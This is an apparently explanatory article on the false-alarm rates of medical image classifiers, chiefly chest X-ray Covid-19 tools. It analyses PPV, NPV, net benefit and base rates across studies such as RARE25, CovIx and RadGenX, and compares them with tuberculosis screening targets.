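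Expected cost takes into account the base rate, both error rates and the cost of each type of error. When the disease is rare, even a poor classifier can have a low expected cost because there are few cases to miss, so its expected cost should be compared with that of flagging no one. At a base rate of 1%, ResNet18 at this threshold has a slightly higher expected cost than flagging no one. At a threshold of 0.35, its expected cost would be 0.030, a third of that of flagging no one.

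The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, does not depend on the base rate or on calibration. A program that gave every infected patient a score of 0.99 and every uninfected patient 0.90 would have a perfect AUC, yet it would flag everyone at a threshold of 0.5. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the AUC measures an ideally calibrated version of the scores instead of the scores a hospital would receive. They propose averaging the harm from errors over the range of base rates a hospital considers plausible.

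The area under the precision-recall curve summarises PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Unlike the AUC, it falls when the disease is rarer. Random guessing gives an area roughly equal to the base rate. But the area averages over thresholds the hospital will never use, and a classifier can score well by finding the obvious cases with few false alarms.

PPV at a fixed sensitivity avoids this problem. The hospital decides what share of infected patients the classifier must detect, and the PPV is the share of positive results that would then be correct. Like any PPV, it holds for only one base rate, and it is imprecise if the test set contains few infected patients.

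### Cancer detection at a base rate of 1%

The 2025 RARE25 challenge used this measure to rank programs that look for early cancer in endoscopy images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that occasionally leads to cancer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of the 11 teams that completed the final test.

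The test set had 23,176 images without cancer and 3,232 images of early cancer or its precursors, a ratio of about seven to one. To reflect routine check-ups, the organisers repeatedly drew samples with 100 normal images for every cancer image. They ranked the teams by PPV at a sensitivity of 90%.

The winning team, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUC of 0.920 on the full test set. Its PPV was 32.0% there but only 3.5% at 100 normal images per cancer image, and no team reached 4% at that ratio. Among 100 cancer images and 10,000 normal ones, the winning program would find 90 of the cancers and raise about 2,480 false alarms.

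The two PPVs imply that the program flagged 27% of normal images in the full test set and 25% in the resampled sets, so most of the difference between 32.0% and 3.5% comes from the base rate. For half of its positive results to be right at the lower base rate, the program would have to flag only 0.9% of normal images while still finding 90% of the cancers.

The winning team, from the same research division as Godau, recalibrated its scores for the expected prevalence using the method Godau and colleagues had published. This could not have improved the team's ranking, because recalibration leaves the images in the same order and the organisers set the threshold by sensitivity. Recalibration would help in practice, when a hospital has to choose a threshold without knowing which patients have cancer.

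At 100 normal images per cancer image, a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, 0.532, but its PPV at 90% sensitivity was lower than the German team's. All the teams could detect advanced cancers. The false positives came mainly from lowering the threshold enough to detect the faintest cancers.

Raising sensitivity can sharply lower the PPV, as internal results from another team, at the University of York, show. The team reported an accuracy of 97.25%, a sensitivity of 65.6% and a PPV of 77.8% on images it had kept out of training. These figures fit 32 cancer images and 587 normal ones, with 21 cancers found and 6 false alarms. To reach a sensitivity of 90%, the team had to lower the threshold to 0.0078, and the PPV fell to 8.9%. That corresponds to 29 cancers found and 297 false alarms, so finding 8 more cancers meant flagging 291 more normal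 images.

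## Measuring false alarms in hospitals and deciding whether they are acceptable

The RARE25 organisers simulated a low base rate by resampling stored images. A few research teams have instead run Covid-19 classifiers on patients as they arrived at hospital, or on large groups of patients with symptoms, and counted the errors. Whether a hospital should accept a given number of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged patients next and what would have happened to them without the classifier.

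### A live test in 12 hospitals

In November 2020, M Health Fairview, a hospital group in Minnesota, connected a classifier to its patient records software. According to a University of Minnesota news release, staff would see within seconds of an X-ray that a patient "likely has the virus".

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, tested a DenseNet-121 classifier that received only the lung area of each image. It scored radiographs of adults in emergency departments and wards who had not already tested positive. Between 1 January and 18 March 2021 it made 5,335 predictions, 258 of them (4.8%) for infected patients. Its AUC was 0.70. On public collections its AUC had been above 0.95, which Sun and colleagues called unrealistic.

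They give a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.45. Taken at face value, the classifier found 116 infected patients and raised only about four false alarms among 5,077 uninfected ones. But the precision changes over time in a way that a PPV should not:

| Period in 2021 | Infected | Uninfected | Reported precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 January | 7.1% | 92.9% | 0.95 |
| 12–20 January | 5.0% | 95.0% | 0.97 |
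| 21 January–1 February | 3.8% | 96.2% | 0.98 |
| 2 February–18 March | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0.98 |

PPV normally falls as infection becomes rarer, but the reported precision rises, staying about two percentage points above the share of patients who were uninfected. NPV follows this pattern, so the reported precision is almost certainly mislabelled NPV.

The scores allow a rough estimate of the real PPV. Half of the infected patients scored 0.1 or more, as did about a quarter of the uninfected. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore give 129 true positives and about 1,270 false positives, for a PPV of 9%. In an earlier trial, in July 2020, the classifier was "80% accurate" at finding infections and 62% accurate at excluding other illness, according to the Star Tribune's *M Health Fairview X-ray analysis helps find COVID*. At a base rate of 4.8%, those rates give a PPV of 10%.

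The printed recall leads to a wider range of estimates. If the recall is the sensitivity and the precision is the NPV, specificity was about 90% and PPV about 19%. If both figures describe the uninfected patients, specificity was 45% and PPV about 6%. On any of these readings, at least four in five flagged patients did not have the virus.

Sun and colleagues found no drift in performance, because the AUC was also 0.70 in a pilot week in November 2020, but the base rate that week was 20.4%. With a threshold of 0.1 and the same error rates, PPV would have fallen from 34% in the pilot to 9% by the new year, and a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the change.

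The study, published in a journal in 2022, also compared the classifier with two radiologists on a separate set of 1,638 images, not on the live predictions. The radiologists were somewhat more accurate, at 67.8% and 68.6% against the classifier's 63.5% (Morton, 2022, *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*). On the live patients, always answering "negative" would have been right 95.2% of the time. Because accuracy combines false alarms with missed cases, the comparison does not show who would have raised fewer false alarms on the wards.

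The threshold itself may have been a poor fit. The tool's model card, *Chest Radiograph AI Diagnostic Tool for COVID-19 (M Health Fairview)* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026), states that each institution's threshold maximised the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index does not account for the base rate. At a base rate of 4.8%, maximising the index minimises expected harm only if a missed case is about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

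### Emergency departments in Glasgow

Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues (2021), in *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model*, tested the classifier CovIx on 3,289 radiographs. The patients had come to emergency departments in and around Glasgow with Covid-19 symptoms between June and September 2020, and 249 of the images (7.6%) were from infected patients. CovIx combines three networks pretrained on 284,904 local radiographs from before 2020.

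The AUC was 0.86, with a sensitivity of 55% and a PPV of 40%. Drozdov and colleagues also mention 226 false positives and 105 missed cases, which imply slightly different figures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 144 | 105 | 249 |
| Uninfected | 226 | 2,814 | 3,040 |
| Total | 370 | 2,919 | 3,289 |

By these counts, sensitivity was 58%, PPV 39% and the false-positive rate 7.4%. Accuracy was 89.9%, below the 92.4% that always answering "negative" would achieve. Even so, a positive result multiplied the odds of infection by 7.8, far more than a positive result from COVID-Net did at Emory or in Lima.

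The sensitivity of "up to 0.83" in the abstract is the result for patients aged 49 to 60, the age group with the highest sensitivity of the five. PPV in that group was 61%.

Drozdov and colleagues ran two published classifiers on the same images. COVID-Net flagged 98% of them, so its PPV of 7% matched the base rate. DeepCOVID-XR, a combination of 24 networks, missed 93% of the infected patients and had a PPV of 14%. In its training collection, 89% of images were AP (front to back), compared with 28% of the Glasgow images. If it had learned to give AP images higher scores, it would flag few patients in Glasgow.

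CovIx also flagged 156 of 5,000 emergency radiographs from 2009 to 2019, a rate of 3.1%. This is less than half the rate among uninfected patients in 2020, although Drozdov and colleagues considered it a realistic guide to the classifier's performance. Combining 3.1% with the sensitivity from the live test would give an expected PPV of 60% instead of 39%. The old images came from a random sample of emergency patients, while everyone in the live test had symptoms of Covid-19. Most of the false positives in the live test showed other abnormalities, such as fluid around both lungs and a dense patch in one. RT-PCR may also have missed some infections in 2020.

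The team compared CovIx with four radiologists on the first 100 images from June, 17 of them from infected patients. CovIx found 14 of the 17 and raised three false alarms. The radiologists, by majority vote, found seven and raised four. The size of CovIx's advantage is uncertain, because it found 82% of infected patients in these images but only 58% in the full set, which the radiologists did not read.

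### RadGenX on three continents

*Multi-center validation of an artificial intelligence system for detection of COVID-19* (Kuo, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these tests. Their classifier, RadGenX, averages four networks of a type derived from ResNet. They tested it on 5,894 patients with respiratory symptoms from the United States, Italy and Hong Kong, 2,747 of whom had Covid-19.

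The threshold had been set in advance to reach a sensitivity of 90%, a figure taken from regulators' guidance on antibody tests. On the training hospitals' data, this gave a specificity of 62.6%. In the international test, sensitivity dropped to 79.1% and specificity to 60.5%, with an AUC of 0.79. The AUC was 0.90 for patients with severe symptoms and 0.72 for those with mild ones.

Some hospitals supplied radiographs of uninfected patients from before the pandemic. RadGenX distinguished Covid-19 patients from these patients about as well (AUC 0.81) as from patients with a negative RT-PCR (0.80). Unlike the old images in Glasgow, these radiographs came from people who had arrived with respiratory symptoms. A hospital that wants to use its archive to predict false alarms should also choose patients who arrived with such symptoms.

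PPV in the international test works out to 64%, because nearly half of the patients were infected. Kuo and colleagues recognised that this mix was artificial, so they simulated others by repeatedly drawing 100 infected patients and a varying number of uninfected ones from the 4,559 patients at their own study sites. Average PPV was 50.5% when 33.3% of the patients drawn were infected, and 8.8% when 3.33% were.

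The higher figure agrees with the PPV formula, but the lower one, 8.8%, does not. At a base rate of 3.33%, a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 60.5% give a PPV of 6.5%. Kuo and colleagues may have copied the PPV from the wrong row of their results, because the formula gives 8.8% at a base rate of 4.5%, and they quote the NPV for that base rate in the same passage. The smaller group of patients used in the simulation does not explain the gap. The simulated PPV and NPV at 33.3% imply a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of about 61% for that group, which would give a PPV of 6.6% at the lower base rate. Chance does not explain it either, because each average covers 10,000 draws.

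*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports another hospital test, in which an ensemble averaging ten ResNet-50 networks was run on 110 suspected patients in Lombardy at the height of the first wave. The ensemble correctly flagged 59 of the 74 infected patients and wrongly flagged 7 of the 36 others. The table compares the three classifiers at the same base rate.

| Classifier | Base rate in the test | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | PPV in the test | PPV at 5% |
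|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy networks | 67% | 80% | 19% | 89% | 18% |
| RadGenX | 47% | 79% | 40% | 64% | 10% |
| CovIx | 7.6% | 58% | 7.4% | 39% | 29% |

CovIx has the highest PPV when the classifiers are compared at the same base rate, but a hospital choosing by published PPV would have ranked it last because the PPV from its own test was the lowest.

Like RadGenX, some other programs have performed poorly. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, a program had a sensitivity of 65.1% and a specificity of 65.0%, slightly better than the radiologists' 60.9% and 60.0%. *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, a systematic review, lists another with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 61%. At a base rate of 5%, the two programs would have PPVs of 9% and 10%.

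### RadGenX against radiologists

Kuo and colleagues also compared RadGenX with three experienced radiologists, all co-authors of the study, on 852 images from Granada. Half of the patients had Covid-19. The radiologists' figures are for their majority verdict.

| | RadGenX | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients found | 353 of 426 | 220 of 426 |
| Infected patients missed | 17.1% | 48.4% |
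| Uninfected patients flagged | 184 of 426 (43.2%) | 4 of 426 (1%) |
| PPV in the test | 66% | 98% |
| PPV at a base rate of 5% | 9% | 74% |

The radiologists missed almost half of the cases but hardly ever raised a false alarm. Other human readers have had much higher false-positive rates, averaging 27% in Cochrane's review. The uninfected patients in Granada may therefore have been easy to recognise, perhaps because few had another lung disease. If so, RadGenX's false-positive rate of 43% is harder to justify.

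Part of the difference between RadGenX and the radiologists comes from the choice of threshold. At the published thresholds, in a group of 1,000 patients with a base rate of 5%, RadGenX would find about 41 of the 50 cases and raise 410 false alarms. The radiologists would find 26 cases and raise nine false alarms. RadGenX therefore raises about 26 additional false alarms for each additional case it finds.

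### What a high NPV is worth

Developers often defend a low PPV by pointing to the NPV. Kuo and colleagues report that RadGenX's NPV exceeds 98.5% whenever fewer than 4.5% of patients are infected. They suggest that when Covid-19 is at a low, steady level, clinicians could use a negative radiograph to excuse a patient with symptoms from RT-PCR "with high confidence", saving tests for people more likely to need them. They add that prospective studies would have to confirm this.

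As with chest CT, most of RadGenX's 98.5% NPV comes from the low base rate. At a base rate of 4.5%, flagging patients at random would give an NPV of 95.5%, three percentage points lower than RadGenX's. At a base rate below 1.5%, random flagging would give an NPV above 98.5%.

| Base rate | NPV of a coin toss | NPV of RadGenX | Infected per 1,000 cleared, coin toss | Infected per 1,000 cleared, RadGenX |
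|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 85.3% | 333 | 147 |
| 10% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 100 | 37 |
| 5% | 95.0% | 98.2% | 50 | 18 |
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 10 | 3 |

(The table uses the error rates from the full international test. For the study sites alone, Kuo and colleagues report an NPV of 86.1% at a base rate of 33.3%.)

RadGenX's NPV is highest in the last row, where a negative result changes the probability of infection least. The negative likelihood ratio is a fairer measure because it does not depend on the base rate. It is the share of infected patients whom the classifier clears divided by the share of uninfected patients whom it clears. A coin toss has a ratio of 1. RadGenX's is 0.209 / 0.605 = 0.35, so a negative result cuts the odds of infection to about a third of what they were, which is useful but far from enough to exclude the disease.

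An NPV of 98.2% also doesn't show how many infected patients would go untested. Of 1,000 patients at a base rate of 5%, RadGenX would classify 585 as negative. If the hospital skipped RT-PCR tests for those 585, it would miss about 10 of its 50 infected patients, or one in five. If it skipped the tests for 585 patients chosen at random, it would miss about 29.

### When a confirmatory test follows

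The other part of the defence is that a false alarm does little harm if a cheap, accurate test soon corrects it. For the same 1,000 patients, RadGenX would flag about 40 infected and 375 uninfected people. Suppose all 415 have an RT-PCR test that detects 89% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of uninfected people. About 35 infected patients and four uninfected ones would test positive, giving a PPV of 90%. This assumes that RT-PCR is as sensitive in the patients RadGenX flags as in infected patients generally.

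The argument is strongest when tests are scarce. If the hospital had only 415 tests for the 1,000 patients, giving them to the flagged patients would reach 40 infected patients, compared with 21 if it chose patients at random. For a hospital in the spring of 2020, that near doubling could have justified many false alarms.

If confirmatory tests are plentiful and fast, the hospital can test everyone and has little use for the classifier. Sun and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that rapid PCR tests had already made the need for their tool less urgent. A low PPV is therefore easiest to justify where the confirmatory test is accurate and cheap enough to give to hundreds of flagged patients, but too scarce to give to every patient.

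The burden of false alarms also depends on how long patients wait for a test result. If each flagged patient occupies an isolation room until the result arrives, 375 false alarms use 375 room-days when the wait is 24 hours, but about eight when it is half an hour.

### Net benefit for 1,000 patients

Net benefit puts the cases found and the false alarms on one scale. The user decides how many false alarms it is worth accepting to avoid one missed case. If that number is *w*, then:

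net benefit = true positives − false positives / *w*

Here *w* is the cost ratio used earlier to set a threshold. Published analyses usually divide the net benefit by the number of patients. Flagging no one has a net benefit of zero, so a classifier with a negative net benefit is worse than no classifier.

With RadGenX's 40 true positives and 375 false positives, a *w* of 19 gives 40 − 375/19, or about 20, so the hospital is as well off as if it had found about 20 cases with no false alarms. A *w* of 9 gives 40 − 375/9, or about −2, so the hospital would do better to switch the classifier off.

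| Patients flagged | True positives | False positives | Net benefit, *w* = 19 | Net benefit, *w* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 50 | 950 | 0 | −56 |
| By RadGenX | 40 | 375 | 20 | −2 |
| By CovIx | 29 | 71 | 25 | 21 |

CovIx finds 11 fewer cases than RadGenX but comes out ahead at both values because it raises about 300 fewer false alarms. (The two sets of error rates come from different patients, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

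Before rounding, RadGenX is better than flagging no one if *w* is above 9.5. It is better than flagging everyone if *w* is below 55, because clearing 575 uninfected patients then outweighs missing 10 cases. Outside that range, a hospital would do better to flag all 1,000 patients or none. The two limits are the odds against infection divided by the positive and negative likelihood ratios: 19 / 2.0 = 9.5 and 19 / 0.345 = 55. At a base rate of 1%, the range rises to 49–287, so the classifier would be useful only to a hospital that considered a missed case at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

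Which limit matters depends on what the hospital already does. If an emergency department lets patients with coughs wait together, RadGenX would cause 375 unnecessary isolations, and the department has to decide whether the cases found justify them. If the department already isolates every such patient until the RT-PCR result arrives, RadGenX would add no false alarms and would allow 585 patients to be released early, 575 of them uninfected and 10 infected.

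### What a false alarm costs

Setting *w* requires an estimate of the harm. A patient flagged in error will at least have a swab and spend some hours in a side room. The harm is greater if staff move the patient to a ward for Covid-19 cases, where an uninfected person can catch the virus, or if they stop looking for the real cause of the patient's breathlessness. Heart failure and bacterial pneumonia can trigger false positives, and both need prompt treatment. A hospital can reduce these risks by making sure that a flag leads only to a test and a single room, and that doctors continue to investigate other causes.

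A false alarm costs least when it only changes the order of work. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes a program at a national Covid-19 screening facility that looked for pneumonia of any kind and moved abnormal radiographs up the queue for reporting. A patient flagged in error has a radiologist's report sooner than necessary, and someone else waits a little longer. (The program's live AUC of 0.95 is not comparable with those above, because the reference was radiologists' reading of the images and not RT-PCR.)

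False alarms also affect staff. If nine out of ten alerts are wrong, doctors may start to ignore them all, including the correct one. This alert fatigue lowers the system's sensitivity in practice, even though the classifier's own sensitivity is unchanged. Net benefit calculated from the classifier's counts of true and false positives doesn't include this effect.

A recent study of another task found the same problem with a program that had much higher specificity. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran a detector built on ResNet-50 in a Taipei emergency department for three months in 2023, using radiologists' reports as the reference.

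| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 431 | 148 | 579 |
| No fracture | 1,357 | 18,972 | 20,329 |
| Total | 1,788 | 19,120 | 20,908 |

Specificity was 93.3%, compared with 60.5% for RadGenX, and a positive result multiplied the odds of a fracture by 11. PPV was still only 24.2% because fewer than 3% of patients had a fracture. This meant about 15 false alarms and five correct alarms a day.

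In an earlier test, the same detector had a precision (PPV) of 96.6%. But 257 of the 262 images in that test showed fractures, so even a program that flagged every image would have had a PPV of 98%. The counts are also inconsistent, because Huang and colleagues report eight false positives but only five images had no fracture.

They defend the low PPV by citing an NPV of 99.2%, which they say lets doctors concentrate on a smaller group at higher risk, though a coin toss would have had an NPV of 97.2%. They warn against using the detector alone to rule out a fracture, since it missed about a quarter of fractures. The detector does well in terms of net benefit, with about three false alarms for each fracture found, compared with more than nine per case for RadGenX at a base rate of 5%.

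Some of the apparent false alarms were real fractures. Huang and colleagues reviewed 11 patients with CT scans whom the detector had flagged but whose radiology reports mentioned no fracture. CT confirmed a fracture in seven. The other four false alarms came from the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, a chest-tube marker and image noise. The researchers had picked the 11 cases partly for their clinical interest, so the proportion can't be generalized to all the false alarms. Reclassifying the seven alone would raise PPV by less than half a percentage point.

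Because the doctors in Taipei never saw the detector's output, the study could count false alarms but not measure alert fatigue, extra scans or earlier treatment. Huang and colleagues call for studies in which clinicians see the alerts, with thresholds adjusted to limit false alarms.

### Professional advice and the example of tuberculosis

Radiology societies, including the Fleischner Society and the American College of Radiology, gave little support to using chest radiographs to screen for Covid-19. US guidelines recommended them for monitoring the disease but not for diagnosing it, according to AuntMinnie's *Is chest x-ray useful for diagnosing COVID-19 in the ER?* But hospitals kept using them for triage while waiting for RT-PCR results.

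The College later wrote a specification for such software, ACR's *COVID 19 Compatible Chest Radiograph Pattern*. The program would estimate the likelihood of lung disease compatible with Covid-19, in a setting where radiography often follows a positive RT-PCR. Most of these patients are infected, so false alarms for infection are few. According to the specification, up to 60% of radiographs are also normal in early or mild disease. A classifier that relied on visible signs could therefore find as few as 40% of patients with early or mild disease, however well its developers set the threshold.

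In tuberculosis screening, health authorities accept a far lower PPV. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended software as an alternative to human readers for interpreting chest radiographs when screening people aged 15 or over. Its minimum target for a triage test is a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If 1% of those screened have tuberculosis, software that just meets the target flags 9 of the 10 cases in every 1,000 people, along with 297 people without the disease. Its PPV is 3%, a third of RadGenX's at a base rate of 5%.

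The programmes accept this partly because many of the places with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists, and molecular sputum tests cost too much to give to everyone. The software reduces the number of people who need a molecular test from 1,000 to 306. A person flagged in error usually provides a sputum sample and waits for the result, without occupying a hospital bed. Someone with untreated tuberculosis may go on infecting others for months and can die of it, so a *w* well above the break-even value of 33 is easy to defend.

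Even with the same error rates, a programme would need about 334 sputum tests to find each case, instead of 34, if prevalence fell to 0.1%. Programmes therefore screen groups with high rates of the disease and adjust the threshold to local conditions, as the Manila project did with CAD4TB.

A Covid-19 classifier with the same error rates might have been worth using in a similar way in a hospital that was short of tests in 2020. To show this, its developers would have had to report how many tests it saved, how many infected patients were sent to open wards because of its results, and how long wrongly flagged patients spent in isolation. Sun, Drozdov, Kuo and their colleagues measured how often their classifiers were right, but not what happened to patients as a result.
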